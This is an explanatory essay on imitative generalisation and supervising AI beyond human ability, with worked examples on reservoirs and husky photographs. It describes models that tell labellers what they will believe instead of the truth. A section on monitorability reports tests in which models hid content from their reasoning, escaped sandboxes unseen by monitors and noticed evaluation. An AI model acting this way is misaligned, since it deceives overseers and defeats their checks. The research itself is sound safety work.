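# Imitative generalisation and supervision through features of a model's outputs that people can forecast

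## Why people cannot supervise every answer directly

Ordinary training of an AI model needs somebody who can tell a good answer from a bad one, but people can neither answer nor check some questions. Two approaches address this problem. In the first, a proposed method called imitative generalisation, a machine searches for background knowledge that people find plausible and that helps them predict cases with known answers. People then use that knowledge to answer new questions, and a model learns to imitate their answers. The second approach is less demanding for people, who forecast only simple properties of a model's output, such as its length or whether a figure in it goes up or down. Developers then train or check the model against those forecasts.

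Suppose a water authority is deciding whether to build a second dam. It has sixty years of records on rainfall, river flow and reservoir levels, and it asks a model how full the reservoir will be in thirty years. Nobody can check the answer before the authority has to decide. Its engineers could score forecasts by how sound they seem, and training could reward high scores. Suppose they score forecasts on a hundred questions. On ninety, the best available estimate is also the one they find most convincing, but on the other ten their intuitions are wrong. A model that always gives its best estimate gets full marks on only the ninety, while a model that gives whatever the engineers will find convincing gets full marks on all hundred. Training on the scores therefore favours the second model, because of its answers to the ten questions on which the authority had most to learn.

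Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, illustrate misalignment with a very similar case, in which a system gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, although it "knows" (in a loose sense) that they are wrong. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability between AI systems and people widens, and they see no reason for AI ability to stop at human level. They cite AlphaFold as an existing example of such a gap, since it predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person can.

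### Known questions and the questions that matter

The symbol *x* stands for a question and *y* for its answer. The known set D contains questions with known answers, such as "given the records up to 1990, how full was the reservoir in 1995?" The target set D* contains the questions that matter and have no answers yet, which here are the thirty-year questions.

Machine learning works best when the training and test cases are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that both are drawn at random from the same pool. A developer who trains a model on a random half of D can score it on the other half to get a fair estimate of how it will do on similar questions. That score estimates only average performance, and it won't reflect failures too rare to appear in the sample. The developer doesn't have even this estimate for D*, where the horizon is longer, the climate may have changed,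 and there may be a second dam upstream. Such a difference in kind between the cases a model is trained on and the cases it is used on is called a distribution shift.

In 2020, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, distinguished accessible information from inaccessible information. He defined information as accessible if people can check it using other things they can check, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right also supplies it. All other information is inaccessible. For example, developers can score a model's predictions of what a person called Alice will say next by waiting to hear what she says. The model may well represent Alice's thoughts in detail, since thoughts help to explain words, but developers cannot test its account of those thoughts against the thoughts themselves.

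*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a world with machine learning but without Newtonian mechanics. Astronomers there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it then accurately predicts positions many days ahead. They can check each prediction by observing the planet on the night in question, but they have no way to check a statement about the planet's mass, even if the network uses something very like mass in its calculations.

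The weak part of the definition is the clause about the simplest model, which drew an early objection. A network that correctly reports next week's reservoir levels may or may not be right about the next decade, and people who cannot check the next decade cannot tell whether it is. Christiano was unsure whether long-range forecasts count as accessible.

### The human simulator

Developers could try to train a model to report inaccessible facts anyway. Christiano's first argument is about what they would get.

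Developers with a model that predicts checkable things well want an honest reporter, meaning the same model plus some machinery that turns its internal picture of the world into answers people understand. A training signal that demands plausible, consistent accounts of Alice's thoughts will rule out the bare predictor, which produces no such accounts. However, a policy can pass the same test by predicting which answer the labeller will find most believable, rather than answering the question asked. Christiano called this the instrumental policy, and later writing calls a model that follows it a human simulator. The predictor already has the means to work out what a labeller will believe, because that belief shows up in the labeller's scores, which are checkable.

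Neural networks tend to learn simpler rules, which favours the simulator. Suppose that the honest reporter needs *t* bits of description on top of the predictor, that the simulator needs *s* bits, and that each extra bit halves the chance of training producing a rule. The simulator is then 2^(*t*−*s*) times as likely as the honest reporter, or about a million times as likely if the difference is twenty bits. The argument doesn't include values for *t* and *s*, so it doesn't estimate the danger, but it shows that a small difference in description length would be enough to make the simulator far more likely.

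The labels also favour the simulator. Where labellers make mistakes, the honest reporter scores lower because its answers don't match the labels, while the simulator reproduces the mistakes. If the labels were perfect, the two would score equally well and the data could not distinguish them. A more capable model doesn't help, because it predicts its labellers' beliefs more accurately than a weak one, so the simulator scores better as models improve.

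Christiano uses an analogy to explain why people should not give up on inaccessible questions and steer only by checkable ones. A company that made every decision by A/B test, comparing two versions of a product on some easily measured number, would sacrifice everything it did not measure, from the upkeep of its code to the goodwill of its customers. For AI, *Notes on Learning the Prior* warns that agents that can use inaccessible information may outcompete agents that pursue only checkable goals on people's behalf, and that some may use that advantage to seek influence.

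### The wrong prior

The second argument, also from 2020, applies even when every label is correct. Suppose that in the authority's sixty years of records, it restricted irrigation in every year of low rainfall. The records would then fit the rule that low rainfall empties the reservoir and the rule that restriction orders empty it equally well. No engineer would accept the second rule, but a network might learn it, particularly if an order enters the data as a single yes or no while rainfall arrives as daily readings from forty gauges. If the authority then lifted restrictions permanently, the second rule would predict a full reservoir through any drought.

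In Bayesian terms, the prior is how plausible a rule seems before anyone compares it with the data, and the likelihood is the probability that the rule gives to the data. The posterior, the degree of belief that each rule deserves once the data are in, is the product of the two, rescaled so that the posteriors of all the rules add up to one. In the reservoir case both rules have the same likelihood, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds, however many more years of the same kind of data the authority collects. If an engineer starts at 99 to 1 in favour of rainfall and a network starts at 3 to 1 in favour of restriction orders, the data will not change the odds for either of them.

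*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a network's "prior" as shorthand for its inductive biases, the features of its architecture and training that make it more likely to fit some functions than others. Networks do not contain an explicit list of rules with a probability for each.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each possibility, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then average these logarithms, using the first set of probabilities as the weights. For the engineer (0.99 and 0.01) against the network (0.25 and 0.75) this comes to

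$$0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.25} + 0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.75} \approx 1.32$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Identical beliefs give zero. The order matters: with the network's probabilities as the first set, the figure is 2.89.

A more speculative version of the argument concerns goals. Training might produce a model that predicts well only as a means to some simple goal, and such a model might stop predicting well once it expected no further correction. Christiano attributes both this problem and the human simulator to a "wrong universal prior, one that fails to really capture our beliefs". The argument from the reservoir error is better supported, because errors of that type are familiar from ordinary machine learning, while the version about goals depends on disputed claims about what networks learn. A prior closer to human beliefs might not solve the problem with goals,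 and a technique that did solve it might make such a prior unnecessary.

### How much a reviewer can see

When people cannot check a model's answer, they may still be able to check how the model reached it. Many current models write out their reasoning, and developers typically have one AI review another's actions and reasoning text, as described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government that tests frontier models before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from its actions, its outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

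In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. They expected its foundations to erode unless somebody intervened. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported test results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the Institute had anticipated.

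A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best model AISI had tested earlier, the figure was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. That test covered only explicit instructions, and AISI has no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

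AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, tested in a pre-release version with its safeguards off, escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of its attempts, against less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still finds monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

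A monitor looks for misconduct, and a thirty-year forecast can be badly wrong without any, so these tests do not measure whether an engineer can judge one. They are still relevant to the dam because the written reasoning is the part of the model's work that an engineer could have followed, and a model that solves a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning leaves the engineer little to follow. Another result is relevant to the shift from D to D*. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a model can tell a test from real use, its good conduct in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

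### Helping the judge, and asking the judge for less

Shah and colleagues plan to have AI help people oversee sufficiently powerful systems, rather than rely on human overseers alone. Amplification and debate are the two best-known such schemes. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts that AI helpers answer, such as how rainfall will change, how much water farms will draw, and how much will evaporate. In debate, two AIs argue for different answers, and a person judges between them.

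Both schemes depend on reasons that a person can follow step by step, but some knowledge can't be broken down that way. A model trained on the records of a million rivers may make reliable predictions about a particular river, with only its track record as evidence that they are right. To reconstruct such a prediction, the helpers would have to go back through the whole dataset each time a question depended on it, which would take an impractical amount of computation. Otherwise, the developers can either discard such answers, and lose the use of the model's ability, or accept them on trust.

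In 2020, Christiano proposed a way to fill this gap, which he called "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, published a simplified account in 2021 that called it imitative generalisation. A machine searches for a hypothesis *z*, such as a few pages on what drives reservoir levels, that people find plausible and that lets them predict the answers in D. People use the best one found, *z**, to label a random sample of D*. A final model, the imitator, learns to reproduce their labels and answers the rest of D*. The step from D to D* therefore depends on human judgment. The imitator only extends human labels across a single pool, which is the IID setting where networks are dependable. A *z* in which restriction orders cause low water would fit the records, but it would not be chosen because people would find it absurd. In a podcast interview quoted in *Notes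 on Learning the Prior*, Barnes denied having "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work", but called it the right sort of direction.

The other method does not use *z*. An engineer who could never write the thirty-year forecast may still be willing to say, before reading it, that there is an 80% chance it will show a lower reservoir level than today's, and a 99% chance that its figures for inflow, outflow and storage will add up. Each prediction concerns a coarse feature of the output, written φ(*y*), and developers can hold the model to these predictions by constraining how often each feature appears. Imitative generalisation has to give people enough knowledge to predict the whole answer, so it fails if no *z* can contain that knowledge or if people cannot use the *z* they get. Forecasting coarse features requires only what people can already predict, but it leaves the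 rest of the answer, its free parameters, to be determined by training alone. For the water authority, these could include the actual level of the reservoir.

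## The imitative generalisation procedure, with a worked example

Christiano built up the procedure from two easier cases, neither of which needs a hypothesis *z*. In the first, both D and D* are small. If the water authority has sixty years of annual records and a dozen questions about the future, it can hire forecasters, give them a month with the records, and ask them for a probability on each question. This takes no machine learning, and the forecasts are as good as people can make from sixty rows of figures.

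In the second case D is still small, but D* is large. The authority might have 40,000 questions, one for each combination of valley, month and rainfall scenario. It pays forecasters to answer 500 of them, drawn at random, trains a model to predict the forecasters' answers, and uses the model for the other 39,500. As in the full procedure, people generalise from the past to the future, and the model only extends their answers to other questions from the same pool. This also works when D is large, as long as each question depends on a part of D small enough for a forecaster to read.

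Neither arrangement works if D holds the records of a million rivers and every question depends on all of them, which is the case *z* is meant for. Christiano pictured *z* as a few pages containing a handful of explicit forecasting models, some background assumptions, and estimates of many quantities. People then answer two sorts of question about *z*, neither of which requires reading D. They judge how plausible *z* is in itself, which gives the human prior. They also assume *z* is true and judge one known case at a time, such as how likely it is that a particular reservoir was less than half full in August 1995, which gives the human likelihood.

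The search then looks for the hypothesis with the highest total:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log \mathrm{Prior}(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P(y\mid x,z)\Big]$$

Here Prior(*z*) is the human prior, and P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that people assign to *y*, the known answer to question *x*, when they assume *z*. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so the best total is the one closest to zero.

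*Notes on Learning the Prior* derives the formula from Bayes' rule, under which the posterior of *z* is proportional to its prior times the probability *z* gives to D. If the cases in D are independent given *z*, that probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual cases. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the constant of proportionality drops out because it doesn't affect which *z* has the highest posterior. The independence assumption also lets people judge one case at a time.

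### Three models and four steps

Enough people could supply every number in the formula directly. But a search that tried 10,000 hypotheses against a billion known cases would need ten trillion judgments, or about three million years of work at ten seconds each. Developers would therefore collect a sample of judgments and train models to imitate them. The version in Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) uses three such models.

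| Model | What it estimates | The question that people answer to supply its data |
|---|---|---|
| Prior model | The log of the human prior for any *z* | How plausible is this *z*? |
| Likelihood model | The log of the human likelihood for any *z* and any case in D | If *z* is true, how plausible is *y* as an answer to *x*? |
| Imitator | The log of the probability that people give to an answer on D* with the help of *z** | If *z** is true, how plausible is *y* as an answer to this new question? |

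The procedure has four steps:

1. People judge a sample of candidate hypotheses, and a sample of cases from D under those hypotheses. The developers train the prior model and the likelihood model on these judgments.
2. A search looks for the *z* that maximises the prior model's output plus the sum of the likelihood model's outputs over D.
3. While the search runs, people judge samples of the candidates it has reached, and the developers retrain both models on the new judgments.
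4. People use *z** to judge a random sample of questions from D*, and the developers train the imitator on those judgments.

The third step runs alongside the second, and without it the search would bring back the problem the procedure is meant to avoid. Both models learn from judgments about the early candidates, but the search soon reaches candidates unlike those and favours any that the models overrate. Even small errors matter, because the likelihood term adds up over the whole of D. If the likelihood model overrates a candidate by 0.01 nats per case, the candidate gains 10 nats over 1,000 cases, which has the same effect as a prior about 22,000 times higher. New judgments about the current candidates correct such errors. They also make the models' task easier because, as Christiano noted, the likelihood model only has to be accurate for hypotheses close to the current one.

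The likelihood model learns to predict people's judgments, not the true answers. If developers trained it on the true answers, it could learn the patterns in D directly and ignore *z*, and people would learn nothing from the resulting hypothesis. Developers use the true answers only to score hypotheses. Knowledge about rivers can therefore raise the total only if *z* contains it in a form that changes people's predictions.

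In imitative generalisation, *z* scores well only if people who rely on it get the known cases right. In a simpler scheme, developers would reward a model for correct predictions and penalise it when its explanations sound suspicious. Under that scheme, the model could pair good predictions with reassuring explanations that don't reflect how it reached those predictions.

Christiano's original version had one likelihood model, trained on questions from both D and D*. Barnes uses a separate model for each set, so that each model runs only on the set its training data came from, although in practice the models would share most of their weights. A model trained only on judgments about D and then run on D* would be subject to the same distribution shift as an ordinary network.

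Barnes calls the procedure "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and experiments on it are hard to find. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, a post by Caleb Biddulph and colleagues, is about searching for readable instructions. In 2026 a commenter on the post saw big similarities to imitative generalisation but knew of no empirical work on imitative generalisation itself.

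### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the procedure with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but not what the breeds are called, and nobody has written a guide. In D, the set with breed labels, all the huskies are on snow. In D*, the unlabelled set, some are on grass. A network trained directly on D could learn that a picture with a lot of white in its bottom half shows a husky. That rule fits D as well as a description of the animal does, but it misses the huskies on grass in D*.

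Imitative generalisation searches over guidebooks that explain how to recognise each breed. Two guidebooks might differ only in their entry for huskies, with the first describing a husky as a large dog that looks like a wolf and the second stating that a picture with snow in it shows a husky. Labellers who have seen dogs before find the first entry far more plausible, so they might give the first guidebook a prior of 1 in 100 and the second 1 in 1,000,000.

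Barnes assumes that the two rules fit D equally well. As with the two reservoir rules, the odds then stay where the prior put them, at 10,000 to 1 for the first guidebook. Real rules rarely tie, though, and the bad rule may well fit better. Snow is easy to spot, whereas a labeller could mistake a husky for a malamute, which also looks like a wolf. So suppose that labellers who use the dog rule give the correct label a probability of 0.90 on each husky photograph in D, and that labellers who use the snow rule give it 0.95. (These numbers are only illustrative.) With 100 husky photographs, the totals are

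$$\text{dog: } \ln\tfrac{1}{100} + 100\ln 0.90 \approx -4.6 - 10.5 = -15.1$$

$$\text{snow: } \ln\tfrac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + 100\ln 0.95 \approx -13.8 - 5.1 = -18.9$$

The dog rule wins by 3.8 nats, or odds of about 45 to 1. With more photographs the result changes:

| Husky photographs in D | Total for the dog rule | Total for the snow rule | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | −13.8 | Dog |
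| 100 | −15.1 | −18.9 | Dog |
| 170 | −22.5 | −22.5 | Dog, by 0.02 |
| 1,000 | −110.0 | −65.1 | Snow |

The prior favours the dog rule by 9.2 nats, however many photographs there are. Each photograph favours the snow rule by about 0.054 nats, the logarithm of 0.95/0.90. The snow rule therefore overtakes the dog rule at the 171st photograph and leads by 45 nats at the 1,000th.

The procedure requires the labellers to assume the snow guidebook is correct when they label D*, so when they see a husky on grass they might give the label "husky" a probability of only 0.05. If 40% of the huskies in D* are on grass, the correct label gets an average probability of 0.59, compared with 0.90 under the dog rule. The imitator then reproduces these bad labels.

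A human prior therefore does less to rule out absurd hypotheses than the equal-fit version of the example suggests. The prior lowers a hypothesis's score by a fixed amount, while the advantage of a better fit grows with every case. To keep the snow rule's score below its rival's at 1,000 photographs, the labellers would have needed to give it a prior below about 3 in 10²⁶. Nobody can intuitively distinguish that from one in a million, and D may hold a billion cases, which would require a far smaller prior.

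The dog rule can still score higher than the snow rule on a large D if D contains photographs that separate the two rules. A husky on grass gets a probability of 0.90 under the dog rule and 0.05 under the snow rule. That difference of 2.9 nats cancels the advantage that the snow rule gains from about 53 photographs on snow. If 16 of the 1,000 huskies were on grass, the dog rule would score higher, at −110.0 against −112.2. Adding a few deliberately varied cases to D may therefore help developers more than a great effort to get the prior right. Developers can't always get such cases, though, because some don't exist yet, such as the water authority's records from a future climate.

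Near-duplicates make the problem worse. If the 1,000 photographs came from 100 outings, with ten almost identical shots from each, they would carry little more information than 100 independent photographs, and with only 100 the dog rule scores higher. But the formula treats all 1,000 as independent, so it overstates the evidence for the snow rule tenfold. River records have the same problem, because one wet winter raises the level of every reservoir in a region.

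A better guidebook would help too. A third guidebook might say that a husky is a large dog that looks like a wolf, and that whoever took these photographs took all the huskies on snow. Labellers who read it could use the snow as a hint on D, so they might match the snow rule's 0.95. They would also find it much more plausible than the snow rule, with a prior of perhaps 1 in 10,000. If they did match the 0.95, it would lead the snow rule by 100 to 1 at any number of photographs on snow. On D*, they would know that the hint might not apply and would judge by the dog. So the snow rule wins at 1,000 photographs partly because the search offered people only two guidebooks and left out the accurate one.

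Barnes described a harder case of the same kind in the podcast interview with Daniel Filan. One hypothesis that does very well on D is an instruction to copy the output of some large neural network. If the network gave the correct label a probability of 0.99 on each of the 1,000 photographs, this guidebook would score higher than the dog rule unless people gave it a prior below about 4 in 10⁴⁴. People who follow it pass on the network's answers, so they are again trusting a network on cases that nobody can check. Barnes hopes that whenever the network contains some structure that people could understand, a hypothesis that spells out that structure will score higher than one that tells them to copy the network. That would require writing down what the network has learned in a form that people can follow, with little loss of accuracy.

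Barnes points out that the example is artificial in other ways. In real life, the labellers would be given a book about dogs, or allowed to look through D and make their own notes. The procedure is worth the effort only when the patterns in D are too complicated for people to learn in these ways. It also assumes that the models can imitate people's judgments, given plenty of examples. With weaker models, the answers on D* would depend partly on the models' limitations.

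### The same trade-off in a search for prompts

In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) ran a search that also weighed a prior against fit, but without human involvement. They wanted an instruction that would get Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model to recognise hate speech in online comments, and they had only 150 to 300 labelled examples. Their prior was the probability a language model gave to the instruction's text after reading a one-line description of the task. One search optimised for accuracy alone, and another minimised an upper limit on the error rate, which was the training error plus a penalty for instructions with a low prior. The penalty shrinks as examples are added.

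The accuracy search produced a long question that listed race, religion, sexual orientation and other characteristics. It made errors on 8.7% of the training examples and 14.1% of the test examples, and its log prior was −83. The search with the penalty produced "Is this hate speech?", which had a log prior of −17. This question made more errors on the training examples (13.1%) but fewer on the test examples (11.2%). With 160 training examples, the long question's advantage in training was about seven comments, and much of that was plausibly luck.

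The result points in the direction the husky example predicts for a small D, but it is weak evidence. The confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap, and the experiment used only one dataset. Madras and colleagues also drew their test comments from the same collection as their training comments, so the experiment shows at most that a prior can protect against overfitting to a small sample, not that it helps when D* differs in kind from D. Their prior also measured how natural the wording was, and a natural-sounding sentence, such as "If there is snow in the picture, it is a husky", can describe an absurd rule.

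### When the hypothesis is a distribution

In Christiano's account, *z* can express uncertainty rather than being a single guidebook that is right or wrong, as it has been so far. For example, *z* could include a uniform distribution between 2 and 3 for R0, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Barnes likewise describes the candidates as objects that represent distributions over hypotheses, and argues that replacing the log prior in the formula with the KL divergence between *z* and the prior would make the procedure match a correct Bayesian update on all of D.

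Two corrections are needed to make that true. The first concerns a sign. Barnes's formula adds the KL divergence, and it should subtract it. Write *q* for a distribution that gives a weight *q*(*h*) to each definite hypothesis *h*, such as a single guidebook. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(q) = \sum_h q(h) \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P(y\mid x,h) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \mathrm{Prior})$$

The first part rewards *q* for putting weight on hypotheses that fit the data. The second penalises it for moving away from what people believed beforehand. With a plus sign, the second part would reward *q* for moving away.

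The two guidebooks show how much the sign of the KL term matters. If they were the only candidates, their priors would rescale to 0.9999 for the dog rule and 0.0001 for the snow rule. The KL term would then be almost zero with all the weight on the dog rule, and 9.2 nats with all of it on the snow rule. On 100 photographs, *J* is −10.5 for the dog rule and −14.3 for the snow rule. If the KL term were added instead of subtracted, the snow rule would score +4.1 and win easily, because people had found it so implausible.

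Subtracting the KL term is also consistent with the original formula. When *q* puts all its weight on one hypothesis, the KL divergence equals minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's prior, which Madras and colleagues use in their bound. Subtracting the divergence therefore adds the log prior.

Statisticians have known for decades that the Bayesian posterior maximises *J*. *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) traces the result to work by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan in 1975, which Zellner rediscovered in 1988. The proof is short, and *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (2021) sets out its main steps. By Bayes' rule, Prior(*h*) times the likelihood of D under *h* equals the posterior of *h* times P(D), the overall probability of the data. Substituting this into *J* gives

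$$J(q) = \log P(D) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \mathrm{Posterior})$$

The first term doesn't depend on *q*. The second term is zero when *q* equals the posterior and makes the total lower for any other *q*. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) shows that if *J* has only the KL term, the best *q* is the prior, so nothing is learned from the data. It also shows that if *J* has only the data term, all the weight goes to whichever hypothesis fits best. In the husky example, that is the snow rule from the first photograph onward.

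The second correction concerns the order of averaging and taking logarithms. *J* takes the logarithm of the probability that each definite hypothesis assigns to a case, then averages over the hypotheses. People who read a document full of stated uncertainties would naturally average first, combining the possibilities into one probability for the case, and the procedure would then take the logarithm of that. Christiano's account seems to require this second order, since he says that people's predictions will themselves reflect the uncertainty in *z*.

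The two orders can lead to very different results. Suppose people find two hypotheses equally plausible, one that 90% of huskies have blue eyes and the other that 10% do. Of 1,000 photographed huskies, 700 have blue eyes. Bayesian updating makes the first hypothesis nearly certain, because its log-likelihood is almost 880 nats higher than the second's. But people who read a document that gives the first hypothesis a weight of 75% and the second 25% will predict blue eyes with a probability of 0.70, which fits the photographs better than either hypothesis does. If the procedure scores blended predictions, it will settle very close to that document, and more photographs with the same proportion of blue eyes won't change this.

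The blended answer predicts the next husky's eyes better than either hypothesis because it is in effect a third hypothesis, that 70% have blue eyes. But its weights are not the Bayesian posterior over the original two, so anyone who read them as degrees of belief would be misled. Developers could match that posterior exactly by drawing a definite hypothesis at random from *q* for each judgment, asking people about that one alone, and averaging the logarithms of their answers. On D*, they would still want the blended probabilities, because a Bayesian prediction averages probabilities over the posterior.

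### Whether the procedure yields only a single best guess

Writers on the procedure disagree about whether it produces a distribution. Barnes told Filan that the result "isn't intended to be like a MAP, a point estimate". A MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate is the single hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. *Notes on Learning the Prior* argues that it is hard to see how the concrete versions of the procedure described so far could produce anything else. It also points out that Christiano describes *z** as the set of assumptions, models and estimates that works best on the historical data, which sounds like a single best guess.

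The choice between a MAP estimate and the full posterior matters most when the evidence is close. At 170 husky photographs, the posterior is about 50.5% for the dog rule and 49.5% for the snow rule. A MAP estimate would give the labellers the dog rule without any indication of doubt, and one more husky photograph would have given them the snow rule instead. With the full posterior, the labellers would know that both rules were plausible and could give a probability near one half for a husky on grass. The developers could then see that D does not determine the answer.

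The objection in *Notes on Learning the Prior* seems right as a reading of the formula that Christiano and Barnes wrote down. The formula picks one *z*, and its first term is the log of the probability that people assign to that *z*. A single document can still describe a distribution, as the one about R0 does, but then people shouldn't score it by how plausible it seems. If people start out thinking that R0 is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, a document that narrows it to between 2 and 3 should get a penalty of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. One that narrows it only to between 2 and 4 should get a penalty of ln 5, or 1.6 nats. These penalties are KL divergences, and they measure how far a document's claims go beyond what people already believed, which an ordinary judgment of plausibility does not.

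The proposal is clearly meant to use a distribution, and there are good reasons to want one. Geoffrey Irving, in *Learning the smooth prior*, thinks that the statements in *z* will probably need probabilities attached so that *z* can include claims nobody is sure of. But he points out that the objective requires a log probability for *z* as a whole, and that people who can judge one statement about huskies may be unable to combine thousands of these judgments into a single number.

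## Writing the hypothesis as text and searching for a good one

The most direct way to write *z* is as a document in ordinary language. The water authority's document might contain a rule (a wet autumn raises next summer's level more than a wet spring does), an assumption (farms will keep drawing as much water as they do now) and a range for a quantity (evaporation takes 8% to 12% of the stored water each year). In the interview with Filan, Barnes imagined a far longer text, with laws of physics, physical constants and principles that help people understand history. The entries don't need supporting arguments. For example, one could be that conservation of energy works better than analysing forces for a certain type of physics problem, and people can test this by seeing whether it helps them with the problems in D.

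### Why text is hard to search

Training a network relies on a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the score. Text has no gradient, because words don't change by small amounts. A document of 1,500 words, with 50,000 words to choose from at each position, has 75 million one-word variants. Nearly all would be useless, and the only way to find the ones that help people is to try them. Changing "a picture with snow in it" into "a large dog that looks like a wolf" one word at a time also means passing through sentences that help nobody. Christiano thought the search had to be nearly as easy as training a network directly on D for the method to compete with ordinary training, and he thought it looked harder.

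Some skills are also hard to describe in text. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* concedes that explaining how to recognise a breed of dog is probably much harder than showing a few examples, and that labellers who work through a list of features may do worse than people who recognise a dog without thinking about it. Diagrams could help with dogs, because people are good at seeing, but they would help less with protein folding. Barnes told Filan that a text containing everything AlphaFold has learned would be horribly inefficient to search for, and that readers would not understand it at all. Christiano worried that a person who has read a few pages of notes on D will not forecast as well as one who has spent years making forecasts on D and seeing the results.

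The text may also grow too long to read. Christiano came to expect that *z** would need to be about as large as the weights of a network trained on D, since those weights are a compressed record of what the network learned. A modest image classifier has about 25 million weights, or 400 million bits at 16 bits each. If English carries roughly one bit per letter, that is 80 million words, or about two and a half years of full-time reading. This estimate is probably too high, because much of what the weights store is redundant, but even a hundredth of it is longer than *War and Peace*. Christiano and Barnes hoped that AI helpers could read such a text for people, through amplification or debate.

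### Imitating how people revise a hypothesis

They proposed copying how people search for a good *z*. People would write first drafts of *z*, then demonstrate changes that make a draft more plausible or a better fit to the data. A model trained on these demonstrations would propose similar changes much faster. It would skip most of the 75 million one-word variants, because no person would suggest them.

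Christiano wanted to go further and search a compressed space. A generative model trained on people's drafts could represent each draft as a short list of numbers, perhaps 500 of them, with similar lists representing similar texts. If the likelihood model takes these numbers as input instead of the text, the search has a gradient again, and the developers can adjust the numbers as they would adjust weights. They then turn the best list back into a document. This works only if the model of people's drafts is easy to learn compared with everything else, and if searching the compressed space is easier than searching over networks. In 2020 Christiano found both conditions quite plausible but had no evidence for either.

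Large language models have since made the first remedy much easier. Because they are trained on a vast number of human explanations, they can suggest revisions without special demonstrations. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, tested how closely such suggestions follow human learning. Each hypothesis is a short English description paired with a program that carries it out. The prior favours short descriptions, and the likelihood depends on whether the program's output matches the evidence. The method keeps a small pool of hypotheses. When a new example arrives, a language model proposes revisions based on the whole pool, and the method then reweights the pool by how well each hypothesis explains all the examples so far.

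On 250 puzzles in which people had to work out a rule for transforming lists of numbers, the method needed only five proposals per example to predict which puzzles people found hard. An earlier program predicted this far less well, even though it searched through up to 500,000 candidates per example. Like people, the method was also misled by the order of the examples. People who see 30, 31 and 33 tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep that guess even after 24, 21, 36 and 39 have made "multiples of three" the better one. If 31 comes late in the sequence, they settle on multiples of three and ignore it. The effect was stronger in people who had to memorise other numbers at the same time, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues matched this by shrinking the method's pool from 70 hypotheses to 20.

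That is good evidence that language models can propose revisions in place of people, at least on small puzzles. But it also suggests a problem for imitative generalisation, since the result of a search that copies people may depend on the order in which it processes the cases in D. A water authority that started with its records from a decade of drought could end up with a different *z** from one that started with the floods. A larger pool and a random order should reduce the problem.

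### Searching by reflection

The best-developed search over text is for prompts, the written instructions that a language model reads before it starts a task. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a short prompt and runs a model with it on a few training examples. A second language model reads the record of the run, including any error messages, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same examples, it joins a pool of candidates and is scored on a larger set. The procedure repeats until it reaches a preset limit. The paper calls the diagnosis step reflection. It partly does for text what a gradient does for weights, because it suggests what to change next.

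The main baseline was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that updates a model's weights by gradient descent, using only the score of each attempt. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. The scores below are for Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on test questions.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
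| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims against sources (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Delegating without leaking private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

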